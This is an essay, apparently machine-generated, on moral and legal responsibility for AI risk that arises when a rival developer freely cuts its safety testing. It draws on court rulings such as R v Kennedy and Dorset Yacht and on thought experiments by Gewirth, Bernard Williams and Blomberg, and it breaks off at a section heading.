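# Responsibility for AI risk that runs through rivals' free choices

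## The question and the terms it needs

An act that is harmless in itself can make the world more dangerous because of what other people then decide to do. For example, an airline might cut its fares, and a competitor might skip maintenance to match them. Moral philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about how responsible the first party is for harm that results from someone else's free decision. The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build advanced AI systems compete, and one company's launch can give its rivals a reason to hurry.

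Suppose an AI developer, A, announces a new model (a trained AI system) that is well ahead of anything its rival, B, sells. A has tested the model carefully, and it never hurts anyone. B had planned to spend six months testing its own next model for dangerous behaviour before release. After reading A's announcement, B's managers cut the testing to three months to catch up, and they release the model with a fault that the other three months would have exposed. The fault causes a disaster that kills many people.

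A is the *first agent*, whose act comes earlier, and B is the *intervening agent*, whose free act comes between A's act and the harm. The deaths are a *mediated harm* because A's act leads to them only through B's choice. B's decision is an *acceleration*, which means any rival's decision to develop or release AI sooner, or with less safety work, than it otherwise would have.

A's defence is that B chose freely and A forced nobody. A also argues that if it is responsible for whatever a competitor does in response to a good product, then careless companies can block the work of careful ones. Lawyers call a later act that cuts off the first agent's responsibility a *novus actus interveniens* ("a new act coming between").

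The accusation is that A knew how B would respond. A could predict the announcement's effect on B's testing about as well as its effect on A's own sales, and people are still responsible for a foreseeable result when it comes about through someone else's actions.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Some of this quarrel is about words, since people use "responsible" for at least four things.

The least demanding of these terms is "cause". A's announcement caused the disaster in the sense that, without it, there would have been no disaster. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The test counts a great many things as causes. In one of the entry's examples, Henry VIII's obesity probably qualifies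 as a cause of the defeat of the Spanish Armada.

Moral responsibility requires more than passing the but-for test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person is morally responsible for her actions and their consequences if she stands in the right relation to them for others to hold her accountable. Suppose A's announcement so upset B's head of testing that she drove home distracted and hit a tree. A's act passes the but-for test, but hardly anyone would hold A accountable for the crash.

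Blameworthiness requires more than responsibility. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life is responsible for the loss of the leg but deserves thanks. Similarly, A could turn out to be responsible for adding to the danger but not to blame, because the announcement was worth it.

Legal liability is about whom a court can punish or order to pay. A draft encyclopedia entry on the legal philosopher John Gardner's website, also titled *Causation in the Law*, treats legal responsibility as a condition of liability: something has gone wrong, someone has to answer for it, and liability may follow depending on the answer. People who contributed nothing can also be liable, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. And A could be badly to blame even if no court had a rule covering what A did. Legal cases are still useful evidence because judges had to decide them, but a ruling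 that A owes nothing would not show that A did nothing wrong.

### Why B's guilt does not settle A's

A may also be responsible for the disaster even if B, which made a reckless decision with the facts in front of it, is fully to blame. B's full blame would leave none for A only if responsibility were a fixed sum.

Under the ordinary common law rule, each person who made a substantial contribution is causally responsible in full, whatever the others did, and each can owe the victim the whole of the damages. The temptation to think that one person's responsibility reduces another's comes partly from money. The bereaved families have lost a certain amount, and whatever B pays them, A does not have to. Gardner's draft of *Causation in the Law* describes how lawyers slide from the finitude of damages to the idea that causal contribution must be finite too, which makes accusing somebody else the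 best defence. The draft also gives a good counterexample. When one man gets another to shoot somebody, the gunman contributes just as much to the death as he would have if the man behind him did not exist. Presumably the reverse is also true, and the man behind him is no less a murderer because the gunman is fully one too.

We can also keep A's conduct fixed and vary B's. Suppose investigators discover years later that a gas leak in B's boardroom had left its managers unable to think straight, and that A had no way of knowing this. B's blame largely disappears. If blame were a fixed sum, A's share would have to grow, even though A did the same thing with the same knowledge and the same result. That is hard to believe. A's responsibility has to depend on what A did and knew, and on how A's act connects with the deaths.

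None of this proves A guilty. Someone can still hold that a free choice in the middle weakens the connection between A and the deaths, so that a mediated harm deserves a *discount*, meaning that it counts for less than an equal harm done directly. But they need an argument about the connection itself, and B's guilt doesn't provide one. Showing that B is more to blame doesn't help A much either, because A could be much less to blame than B and still bear a lot of blame. In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) argues that, other things equal, the intervening agent is liable to bear more than the first agent, but he accepts that the first agent is still at least somewhat responsible and that this doesn't reduce the intervening agent's responsibility.

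### Triggering and enabling, foreseeing and intending

A can contribute to what B does in two ways. *Triggering* is giving another agent a reason or occasion to act, without giving the means. *Enabling* is giving the means, such as methods, staff or proof that something can be built. In the example, A mostly triggers, because B already had its engineers, its computers and a nearly finished model, and the announcement gave it a motive. Had A also published its training method, it would have enabled B as well. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because a working demonstration is itself know-how. A rival that learns an approach works can stop spending money on the ones that don't.

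Bazargan-Forward draws nearly the same distinction, between enabling and motivating, and suspects that it matters morally, but leaves the matter for later work. The paper also uses "enabling agent" more widely, for first agents of both kinds. Enabling probably seems worse intuitively, because the enabler has handed something over. The law gives some reason to doubt this. Gardner suggests in a draft that a wrongdoer bears more of the risk of what he gives others a reason to do than of what he merely gives them an opportunity to do. His cases are botched rescues and bad medical treatment, though, where the second person was trying to do what he ought to do, whereas B was trying to win customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a condition that bears more directly on A. For a later act to break the causal chain, the later actor must act independently of any motive that the first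 one supplied. Read literally, that condition would deprive A of its legal defence, since B's motive came from A's announcement.

The other distinction concerns A's state of mind. A *foresees* B's response if it expects B to cut its testing, and *intends* it if it announces partly to make B do so, for example because it hopes B will ship something broken and lose its reputation. On the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, this difference can decide whether the act was permissible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* summarises it, people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect that they may not cause on purpose. Most developers will foresee the response without intending it, so the harder cases are of that kind.

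Foresight also comes in degrees. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that there is no danger without A's announcement, that the announcement creates a 60% chance that B halves its testing, and that halved testing carries a 10% chance of disaster. Following Bazargan-Forward, we multiply the two probabilities, so A has imposed a risk of 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. B has imposed a risk of 10%, which is one reason B's conduct looks worse.

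A can also impose more risk than any single rival. If three rivals would each respond as B does, independently of one another, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.94³, or about 17%. The gap between 6% and 10% reflects ordinary uncertainty about what B will do, which the multiplication already accounts for, so it is not a discount of the kind defined above. Someone who believes in the discount has to make the stronger claim that a 6% risk running through B's choice counts for less than a 6% risk from a fault in A's own model. Reducing A's responsibility because B might not have responded, and then reducing it again because B was free, may count the same reason twice.

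### Five questions

With these distinctions in hand, A's responsibility turns on five questions.

1. Would B have halved its testing anyway, or as soon, if A had announced nothing?
2. Did A give B a reason to hurry, the means to hurry, or both?
3. Was B's choice to halve its testing free, given the pressure that A's lead put on it?
4. Did A foresee that B would cut its testing, or even intend it?
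5. Was A's announcement justified, given the response that it risked?

The first is easy to misuse. If B's managers had settled on three months of testing before they heard from A, the announcement had no effect on their decision. More often, the claim is that if A had kept quiet, a third developer, C, would have announced a similar model a month later, and B would have cut its testing then. This is like a case in which one fire burns down a house shortly before a second fire would have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports clear intuitions that the first fire caused the loss, and some courts have expressed the point by saying that a cause must accelerate its effect. In the example with C, A brought B's decision forward by a month. Whether that month matters is a separate issue, and it may not matter much if nobody would have used it to make anything safer.

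The excuse "it would have happened anyway" is even weaker when several parties act at once. If A and C both make announcements on the same morning, and either announcement alone would have panicked B, each can truthfully say that its own made no difference. The essay *who is responsible*, on the site of Indiana University's philosophy department, shows that if this excuse worked, anyone planning a crime could escape blame by recruiting one more accomplice than the job required. So comparing what happened with what would have happened without A's action is a good way to judge how much worse A made things, but it doesn't provide a good general excuse.

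On the third question, a *free choice* is one that a competent, informed agent makes without coercion and with a reasonable alternative. B's choice looks free, because B could have kept to six months and lost some customers. Even bankruptcy seems a reasonable alternative to running a serious risk of killing strangers. But A might have trouble showing that B was informed. If A faked part of its demonstration, B hurried to catch up with something that did not exist, and it would be strange for A to claim that B chose freely.

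As for the fourth, A would have trouble claiming surprise. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes one's opponents more likely to race. The participants were playing an idealised game rather than managing companies, though, and what A knows about B's own record should carry more weight.

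A sensible A would want to rest its case on the fifth question. Perhaps its model finds cancers that doctors miss, and people would also have died if the launch had been delayed. That could be a complete answer, but only if A looked for a less dangerous way to do the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible further condition of double effect, that those who foresee a harm try to minimise it, and cites the political theorist Michael Walzer for the view that they must accept some sacrifice themselves in doing so. A might have left out the boast about being a year ahead, or shared its safety tests with B. The benefit to patients does not justify the launch A chose if a quieter one would have helped them just as much.

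B behaves badly in the example, but a rival's response can also be permissible. Suppose the three months B dropped had looked redundant to every competent engineer who reviewed them, and the fault slipped through by bad luck. Then B did nothing wrong, and A has no share in any wrongdoing by B. The public still faced more risk than if A had said nothing, and A may itself have to answer for that added risk, since anyone who knowingly exposes people to danger needs a good enough reason. A race could in principle consist entirely of such steps, each defensible on its own.

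The report starts with two court rulings and a set of thought experiments, because courts and philosophers have worked on A's defence the longest. It then covers wars and protests, whose leaders also act knowing that the other side may respond badly, followed by models and experiments on how rivals in a race behave. The AI episodes come next because real developers in them stood roughly where A and B stand. These episodes are the founding of the laboratory OpenAI, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and China's 2017 AI plan, Google's reaction to the chatbot ChatGPT, and the developer Anthropic. Street races and gunfights come just before the Anthropic episode because they show opponents being held responsible for one another's acts without any common plan.

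## Two court rulings on a free act that comes between

English judges have both accepted and refused A's defence. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, cleared a drug supplier of manslaughter because the man who died had injected himself. In 1970 the same court had let a yacht owner sue the government over damage done by young offenders who had run away. The theory behind the 2007 ruling comes from *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

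### Where the search for a cause ends

The but-for test counts far too many things as causes, and Hart and Honoré tried to explain how people shorten the list. In their view, as Lipton describes it in *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), courts rely on distinctions that people already draw in ordinary life. When a camper drops a match and a forest burns down, we say that the match caused the fire and ignore the oxygen. If a stranger had found the match glowing on bare rock and used it to light the trees, we would name the stranger instead. The general account, according to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that the search for a cause usually stops at a voluntary act or a coincidence.

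Hart and Honoré attached conditions to this. The second person must act freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, must intend to exploit the situation the first person created, and must not be working with the first person. Even then, the act only "normally" relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. B's managers meet most of these conditions, but perhaps not all. They knew what they were doing and nobody forced them. It is less clear that they exploited anything, since A's announcement threatened their business, and they did not want a disaster. A terrorist who used A's published methods to build a weapon would fit the description much better.

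Someone who gives another person a reason or an opportunity to act can also be responsible without having caused the act. According to the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Causation in the Law*, we naturally say that a person who coerces or deceives someone causes them to act, but we would not usually say this of a person who merely advises, encourages or provides an opportunity. The law still often holds such people responsible, on the basis of a weaker relation that resembles causing in some respects. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout gives the example of leaving a car unlocked in an area with many thefts.

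This weaker relation needs its own rules, partly because the but-for test works badly for decisions. Suppose B's managers had three reasons to cut their testing: A's announcement, an impatient investor and a bonus that depended on the release date. Even the managers may not know whether two of these would have been enough. According to the encyclopedia, advice can contribute to a decision even when nobody can show that the person would have decided differently without it. The same seems true of an announcement, so A cannot escape responsibility just by pointing to B's investor. Triggering and enabling are both forms of this weaker relation, and A's case depends on what the rules for it should be.

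### The supplier and the syringe

The 2007 case, *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, began in a hostel in September 1996. The legal commentary *Causing trouble* (2007) quotes the agreed facts. Kennedy visited the room of another resident, Marco Bosque, who was drinking and said he wanted something to make him sleep. Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a dose of heroin and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself and gave the empty syringe back, and Kennedy left. Bosque then appeared to stop breathing, and died.

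Nobody claimed that Kennedy wanted Bosque dead. The prosecutors relied on a kind of manslaughter that required them to show that an unlawful act by Kennedy had caused the death. Supplying the heroin was a crime, but Bosque's decision to inject it came between the supply and the death. The prosecutors therefore turned to an 1861 statute that makes it an offence to administer a noxious substance to someone or to cause someone to take it. They accepted that they could not show that Kennedy had caused Bosque to take the heroin, but argued that he had, in effect, administered it by handing over a syringe ready for immediate use. The judges rejected this argument because the statute distinguishes between administering a substance to someone and that person taking it, and Bosque had taken the heroin knowing what it was.

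The lower court had also asked when, in general, a person who helps to supply a dangerous drug is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely injects it and dies. The answer, as quoted in a later Court of Appeal judgment, was "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never."

The reason was autonomy. Criminal law assumes that people have free will, with exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and those who act under duress or by mistake. It treats other adults as able to decide for themselves how to act, so one person does not cause another's informed and voluntary decision. The judges quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that he might urge you to do something, tell you that you would gain from it and make you much more likely to do it, but he would not cause your act as a stove causes a kettle to boil. Williams's claim was about who answers for the result, not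 about psychology. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critique of the doctrine, he accepted that people influence one another's behaviour and that a judge could take this into account in sentencing.

The judges applied the principle strictly. They overruled *Rogers*, an earlier decision against a man who had held a belt tight around a drug user's arm during the injection. *Causing trouble* points out that even with the man holding the belt, the injection was still the user's act alone. Kennedy could not be guilty as an accomplice either, because an accomplice must assist a crime, and injecting oneself with heroin was not a crime.

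Bosque is an odd example of a free agent. *Novus Actus and Beyond* notes that philosophers treat an addict taking his drug as a standard example of someone who is not free. The article also compares his case with *Blaue*, in which the victim of an attack refused a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds. The court held that her refusal, though considered and sincere, did not break the causal chain between the attack and her death. If only the freedom of the later choice mattered, one would expect the opposite results.

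A possible explanation, suggested in the article, is that the attacker in *Blaue* had forced his victim to respond somehow, whereas Bosque could have declined. A's position is somewhere between the two, since B would have lost customers by ignoring the announcement.

### The officers and the yachts

The House of Lords case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970) is closer to A's case in one respect, because the person who suffered the loss had not chosen anything. In September 1962 three officers were in charge of a group of youths on Brownsea Island, off the south coast of England. The youths came from a Borstal, an institution for training young offenders. The officers had instructions to keep them under control, but one night they went to bed and left the youths alone. Seven of the youths boarded a yacht, set it moving and hit another, which they then boarded and damaged further. All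 seven had criminal records, and five had escaped from Borstals before.

The judges assumed these facts were true, because they had to decide only whether the officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care. They held by four to one that the officers could, and left it to a trial to decide whether the officers had actually been careless.

The government's lawyers argued, much as A does, that nobody is liable for a wrong by another person of full age and capacity who is not his servant. Lord Reid gave a reply that also works against A. He said the owner was suing over the officers' own carelessness, which they knew would probably lead the youths to do this kind of damage, and not over responsibility for what the youths did.

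Lord Reid accepted that a later human act sometimes breaks the chain of causation. He thought the chain survives only if the act was "very likely to happen", not merely foreseeable. A lottery win, for example, is foreseeable when someone buys a ticket, but it is not the natural and probable result of buying one. If the later act was likely, he did not think it mattered whether it was innocent or criminal, since crime is often what one should expect from carelessness. In this case, the youths were likely to take a boat.

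One of the precedents he relied on is closer to A's situation than the Borstal case is. In 1889 a Scottish court heard a claim by farmers against a promoter who had advertised that a balloon would land at a recreation ground. It landed on a nearby farm, and the crowd broke in and destroyed the crops. The promoter said he had not wanted the crowd there. The court let the claim go ahead because he should have expected his advertisement to draw people who would rush to wherever the balloon landed, even though he had no authority over them and had only given a large number of people a reason to come.

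Lord Reid's demand for likelihood is harder to defend. Weinrib, in *Causation, Care and Criminals*, finds it startling that likelihood should replace foreseeability, and notes that Lord Reid drew on only two of the many cases about intervening acts. The test also works badly for large risks. In the invented figures from earlier, there was a 60% chance that B would halve its testing, which is likely but perhaps not "very likely". If the chance had been 20%, A would have imposed a 2% risk of a disaster (0.2 × 0.1), but on Lord Reid's test B's decision would have broken the chain of causation. A 2% chance of killing many people is far too large to ignore, and it seems strange that A would have no responsibility for it just because B would probably have behaved well.

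Two of the other judges relied on narrower grounds. Lord Pearson accepted that people are not generally responsible for what a stranger deliberately chooses to do, but the youths were not strangers to the officers, who had control over them. Lord Diplock thought the officers owed a duty only to people with property nearby that an escaping youth was likely to take or damage. He reasoned that everyone runs some risk from criminals, escaped or not, and the law gives a remedy for that only against the criminal. The officers' carelessness added the risk that youths on the run would seize nearby property to help them get away.

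Viscount Dilhorne, who dissented, doubted that anyone could base such a line on foresight. Escaped prisoners foreseeably steal cars and food many miles away, so a duty that depended on foresight would extend to everyone they robbed. He thought Parliament should decide whether to create a duty.

### Why the rulings differ

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Kennedy faced a conviction for killing someone, and courts have good reason to require a close connection between a person's act and a death before they call that person a killer. In the yacht case, a loss had already happened and somebody had to pay for it. Lord Reid saw the choice as between an innocent owner and the department responsible for its careless officers.

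This cannot explain everything, because criminal courts also sometimes disregard a later free act. *Novus Actus and Beyond* mentions a suspect who used another person as a shield against the police. An officer fired and killed that person. The officer had acted voluntarily, and carelessly enough to justify a civil claim, but the shot did not break the chain of causation between the suspect's conduct and the death.

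Who was hurt also matters. Bosque both made the intervening choice and was its victim. To treat his death as Kennedy's doing, the judges would have had to deny that he could decide what to put into his own body. The yacht's owner had no part in the youths' decisions, and respecting their choices gives no reason to make him bear the loss. Hart and Honoré did not limit their rule to people who harm themselves, but the argument from autonomy is strongest in those cases.

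The cases also differ because the officers had a duty to control the youths. They had the power to stop the youths and orders to use it, so they could be at fault for doing nothing. Kennedy had no authority over Bosque and no job that required him to supervise anyone.

Under the last test, the *scope-of-risk test*, people answer for a harm only if it comes from one of the risks that made their conduct wrongful. Going to bed was careless on Brownsea Island only because the youths might take a boat, so it would be absurd if their taking a boat excused the officers. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, contains a matching pair of rules. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, somebody else's misconduct. Where an independent act also contributed to the harm, section 34 limits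 liability to harms that result from the risks that made the first person's conduct wrongful. Neither section requires the later act to have been very likely, which avoids the trouble with Lord Reid's test.

But the scope-of-risk test does not explain why Kennedy won. One obvious reason to ban supplying heroin is that users may inject it and die, as Bosque did. On that test alone, Kennedy looks more responsible than the officers. He won because Bosque was an adult who chose the risk for himself, and because criminal law sets a strict standard for responsibility. Neither reason helps A if the question is whether it has any moral responsibility for the deaths of people who never chose the risk.

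### The two developers

Kennedy's case still helps A somewhat. If Kennedy, who filled the syringe, did not cause Bosque to inject himself, it is hard to see how A, who only supplied a motive, caused B to cut its testing. The autonomy rule has an exception for deception, which would cover a faked demonstration. Williams also excluded people who act under pressure or stress resulting from the first person's conduct, but if losing some customers counted as such pressure, hardly any decision in a competitive business would be free.

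A's motive could matter too. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses *Field*, in which a man encouraged another, from whom he stood to inherit, to drink himself to death. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, but the trial judge told the jury that his decision was informed only if he knew that the defendant intended the drink to kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. The article describes this as puzzling, since the defendant's intention did not change what the victim was drinking. But the result seems right, and by the same reasoning, if A made its announcement in order to provoke a botched release, it could not rely on B's "informed" choice.

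The yacht case counts against A, because A expected the kind of decision B made and the victims had no part in it. But A has no custody over B. The officers could have stayed awake, whereas A cannot order B's managers to finish their tests, so most of what the judges said about controlling others does not apply to A. A may still bear some responsibility, because the complaint is about something A did rather than a failure to restrain B, and the balloon promoter could not control the crowd either.

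The other difference is that competing is normally lawful. Lord Reid said that traders are entitled to damage their rivals' interests by promoting their own. If B loses half its customers because of A's announcement, B has no complaint. But that entitlement covers losses to rivals, and the people who died in the disaster were not competing with anyone. To justify endangering them, A needs another reason, such as the good its model will do or the burden of keeping quiet about every advance.

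The scope-of-risk test cannot supply that reason, because it applies only once we know why the conduct was wrongful. Suppose the only thing wrong with A's announcement was that it revealed a customer's private data. The disaster would be unrelated to that wrong, so A would not be responsible for it. If the announcement was instead wrong because it was likely to make B rush, the disaster is within the risk that made it wrong. The fifth question, about justification, is whether the announcement was wrong for that reason.

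Giving the Borstal youths some freedom was part of their training, and this unavoidably created some risk for the neighbours. Lord Pearson held that the value of the training affected how much care the officers had to take, but did not excuse them from taking any. Similarly, the benefits of A's model could justify launching it despite some danger from B, but they would not justify ignoring B altogether.

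Lord Diplock's limit applies less well to AI. A disaster caused by B's model might hit anyone, so nobody would be at special risk as the yacht's owner was. The limit makes sense for courts, which would otherwise face an enormous number of claims, but it would be perverse as a moral rule because A would be less responsible the more people it endangered.

### Whether the law is evidence about morals

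One could object that none of this bears on A's moral responsibility, because legal causation is really legal policy. Some theorists hold that the only truly causal question is whether an act was a condition of the harm. The 2005 *Causation in the Law* reports that they would settle the rest by asking directly how to share social risks fairly, or who could have avoided the loss most cheaply.

The two cases give the objection some support. In the yacht case, Lord Diplock agreed that the issue was ultimately one of public policy. In Kennedy's case, the judges quoted Williams's argument that if instigators counted as causes, the legal distinction between perpetrators and accomplices would disappear. That may be a good reason to keep the rule in law, but moral judgments don't require sorting people into those two categories.

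The reply relies on Hart and Honoré's claim that courts draw on ordinary causal judgements. If that is right, the cases show how careful people applied those judgements when a conviction or a large bill depended on the answer. I find this only partly convincing, because ordinary judgements can be mistaken, and *Blaue* and Kennedy's case suggest that courts apply them inconsistently.

A better reply is that some of the judges' reasons would be good whatever the law was. Lord Reid's point that people are responsible for their own carelessness, even when it causes harm through other people's actions, does not depend on any statute or on who can afford to pay. The argument from autonomy is also a moral one, so it is open to moral criticism. Respect for B's managers as adults who make their own decisions is a reason to hold them responsible for the disaster, but it does not settle whether A is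 responsible too. The philosopher Blomberg has examined the moral version of the autonomy doctrine and rejects it.

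## Thought experiments on responsibility for what others freely do

Unlike judges, philosophers can invent cases and change one detail at a time. The case most useful to A comes from Alan Gewirth's *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981). Terrorists credibly threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth held that Abrams must refuse, and that if the terrorists then destroy the city, they are responsible for the deaths and Abrams is not.

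### Abrams and his mother

Gewirth had to explain how Abrams could refuse without violating the rights of everyone in the city. According to Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a set of course notes on the article, Gewirth considered and rejected three familiar explanations: that Abrams does not intend the deaths, that he lets people die rather than killing them, and that failing to save people is not a failure to respect them.

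He relied instead on the *principle of the intervening action*. Suppose a first agent's act leads to a harm only through someone else's later act. On Gewirth's principle, the first agent is not morally responsible for the harm if the later agent knew the relevant circumstances and either intended the harm or caused it recklessly. His reasons were that the later act is the more direct cause and that it alone is sufficient for the harm as it actually happens.

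This would clear A completely. B's managers were reckless, because they cut their tests knowing it was dangerous, so B alone would be responsible for the deaths.

The principle also offers a clear place to stop counting consequences. CEI's *Philosopher's Corner*, a blog post by an intern at an American think tank, argues that the only other limit that isn't arbitrary is no limit at all, because nobody could explain why a person should answer for the first four reactions to what he did but not for the fifth. But foresight also sets a limit. A could predict that B would cut its testing, and perhaps that a disaster would lead to new laws, but at some point A could no longer predict what would follow. The post also argues that if Abrams bore some of the responsibility, the terrorists would bear less than all of it, but this wrongly treats responsibility as a fixed sum.

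Most people probably agree that Abrams should refuse to torture his mother to death, but the principle may not be the reason. The act is monstrous, and the terrorists made the city's survival depend on Abrams in order to control him. A, by contrast, could have kept quiet without doing anything terrible, and B was not trying to manipulate A.

Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, tests the principle by changing the case. In one version, the terrorists make a much less important demand. Suppose they want a cup of coffee (the coffee is an invented detail) and Abrams refuses because he is busy. The terrorists still know what they are doing, so under the principle Abrams still has no responsibility for thousands of deaths. A defender of the principle could reply that Abrams isn't responsible for the deaths but does wrong by failing to prevent them when doing so would require so little sacrifice.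 This reply is reasonable, but it leaves A with little defence, since a quieter launch might also have required little sacrifice.

Green also asks what follows if Abrams gives in. The terrorists are then the first agents, and Abrams acts knowingly and intentionally between their threat and his mother's death. According to Pomona College's notes on the class discussion, the principle would make Abrams completely responsible, although the terrorists forced the choice on him. One could repair the principle by requiring the later act to be free, and A could still use it because A did not threaten B.

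A's appeal to B's recklessness is harder to defend. Suppose B's managers had merely been careless and failed to notice that the missing tests mattered. They would have neither intended the disaster nor been reckless about it, so the principle would not remove A's responsibility. The worse its rival behaved, the less A would have to answer for. A company with notoriously reckless rivals could announce whatever it liked, while one with well-meaning but clumsy rivals would have to be careful. This seems backwards, because a rival's known recklessness makes the harm easier to predict.

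Gewirth's two reasons don't remove the difficulty. The first is that B's act was the more direct cause, but the argument was supposed to show why that matters. The second is that B's decision was sufficient for the disaster, but it was not sufficient on its own, since it carried only a 10% chance of one. If "sufficient" means sufficient given everything else that was true at the time, A's announcement may have been sufficient too, because of how B's managers were disposed to react.

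### George and the keener chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams (not the lawyer Glanville Williams, whom the judges quoted in Kennedy's case) gave a more cautious version of the defence. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he described George, a chemist who has small children and poor health and cannot find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says the research will continue whatever George does, and that if he declines, the job will go to a chemist with no such scruples, who will push the work along faster.

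Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, seems to imply that George should take the job. Bernard Williams traced this to the assumption, which he called *negative responsibility*, that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If that were true, George would have to give up a conviction he had built his life around because of what somebody else planned to do. Williams thought this was an attack on George's integrity, and that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves.

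Bernard Williams accepted that other people's plans can matter. In a companion case, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives from execution by shooting the twentieth himself, and Williams conceded that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. But he objected that utilitarians treat the executioner's intentions as just one more fact for Jim to take into account, and so overlook that the killings would be the executioner's.

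Part of this objection also helps A. Anyone who said that A must plan its whole business around B's bad habits would be making A responsible for B's projects in much the same way. But the objection defends George's refusal to take part in something harmful, whereas A went ahead with something profitable and could have left out the boast about being a year ahead without betraying any conviction. A's critics also blame it for something it did, while George's critics blame him for what he would fail to prevent.

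### A truth told to a killer

The contrary view is that another person's intervening free choice makes no difference to the first agent's responsibility. Blomberg (2023) defends this view in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another’s Free Intentional Action* by comparing two murders.

In *Lone Killer*, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He aims a gun at him, knowing that if he fires, Mouzone will die with probability 0.8. He fires, and Mouzone dies.

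In *Testimony*, Omar, an armed robber, believes that the person he loved died in an accident. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered that person. Stringer also knows that if he tells Omar, there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and that Mouzone will die as a result. He tells Omar in order to bring this about. Omar wants revenge but could resist the desire. He freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him.

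Blomberg says that in every legal system he knows of, Stringer would not be liable for the killing in *Testimony*. He argues in four steps that Stringer is nevertheless as much to blame for that killing as he is for the one in *Lone Killer*.

1. Stringer is responsible for his own bodily movement. In *Lone Killer* he bends a finger, and in *Testimony* he moves his lips and vocal cords. In both cases he acts freely, knows what he is doing and why it matters morally, is capable of moral feelings such as guilt, and acts on desires that are his own.
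2. He is to blame for that movement, because it is wrong and shows his ill will towards Mouzone. What makes it wrong is that he means it to lead to Mouzone's death.
3. Responsibility and blame carry over from an act to its result if the person intended and foresaw the result, and if the act caused it in roughly the way he foresaw.
4. In both cases, Stringer's movement caused Mouzone's death in roughly the way he intended and foresaw.

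It follows that Stringer is responsible and fully to blame for the killing in both cases. Blomberg uses "fully" to mean that Stringer has no excuse and that his blame is in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw, not that he alone is to blame. Omar is fully to blame too. Blomberg leaves open whether Stringer "killed" Mouzone in *Testimony*. That may depend on what the word means, and a person can be responsible for a killing that someone else carried out.

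Anyone who blames Stringer in *Lone Killer* will find the first two steps hard to deny. The third is more controversial, because some philosophers think that people are to blame only for what they directly control, and nobody controls a bullet after it leaves the gun. On that view, though, Stringer is to blame only for trying to have Mouzone killed, and he tried in both cases, so he would still be equally to blame in each.

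A's best hope is therefore the fourth step. One could say that nothing Stringer did *caused* Omar to shoot, because free actions have no causes apart from the people who perform them. The philosopher Jimmy Doyle argued this in 2005, after suicide bombers attacked London and critics of the Iraq war held British prime minister Tony Blair partly responsible. In *Jimmy Doyle on human agency*, Bertram (2005) observes that if Doyle were right, much of history and social science would rest on a mistake, since economists and psychologists constantly treat one person's action as a cause of another's.

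Doyle's view would not help A much even if it were correct. In the discussion that followed, the economist John Quiggin objected that the view would clear Osama bin Laden of the attacks of 11 September 2001, because other people carried them out. Doyle answered that people can be responsible for more than they cause, for example when they tempt, incite or predictably enrage someone. If that is right, A's critics can drop the word "cause" and say that A predictably alarmed B.

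Blomberg replies that one person can cause another's free act without making it inevitable. Suppose Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the only antidote. Omar can decide whether the poison kills Mouzone, but if he withholds the antidote, Stringer's poison is still a cause of the death. In *Testimony*, Omar can likewise decide whether Stringer's words lead to a death.

One could also resist the fourth step by arguing that Stringer's influence over Omar was too fragile. A gun fires almost whatever else happens, but Omar might have seen a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home. Some philosophers think a person is responsible for a result only if he causes it robustly, meaning that his act would still have produced it in somewhat different circumstances. Blomberg answers that Omar's taste for revenge might be very reliable. In any case, if a murderer could predict that a contraption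 of marbles, pulleys and candles would kill his victim, he would be no less guilty because a draught could have stopped it. Experiments by Grinfeld and colleagues suggest that people assign more responsibility to robust causes, but Blomberg notes that the experiments did not separate robustness from foresight.

He also asks what happens if Stringer lies. In *Deception*, the death really was an accident, and Stringer frames Mouzone with false evidence. Many people will blame Stringer for that killing. But Stringer can predict Omar's reaction equally well in both cases, and he wants the same result. Concluding that Stringer is more to blame because the lie makes Omar less guilty again treats blame as a fixed sum. Blomberg cites several critics of the fixed-sum idea, including the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985).

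He allows that the law may be right to treat *Testimony* differently. Courts look at events afterwards and from the outside, so they often cannot tell what a person foresaw. Unlike a lie or a threat, a true statement usually isn't good evidence of foresight and ill will. But the limits of what a court can prove give no moral excuse to someone who knows what he expected.

### From Stringer to A

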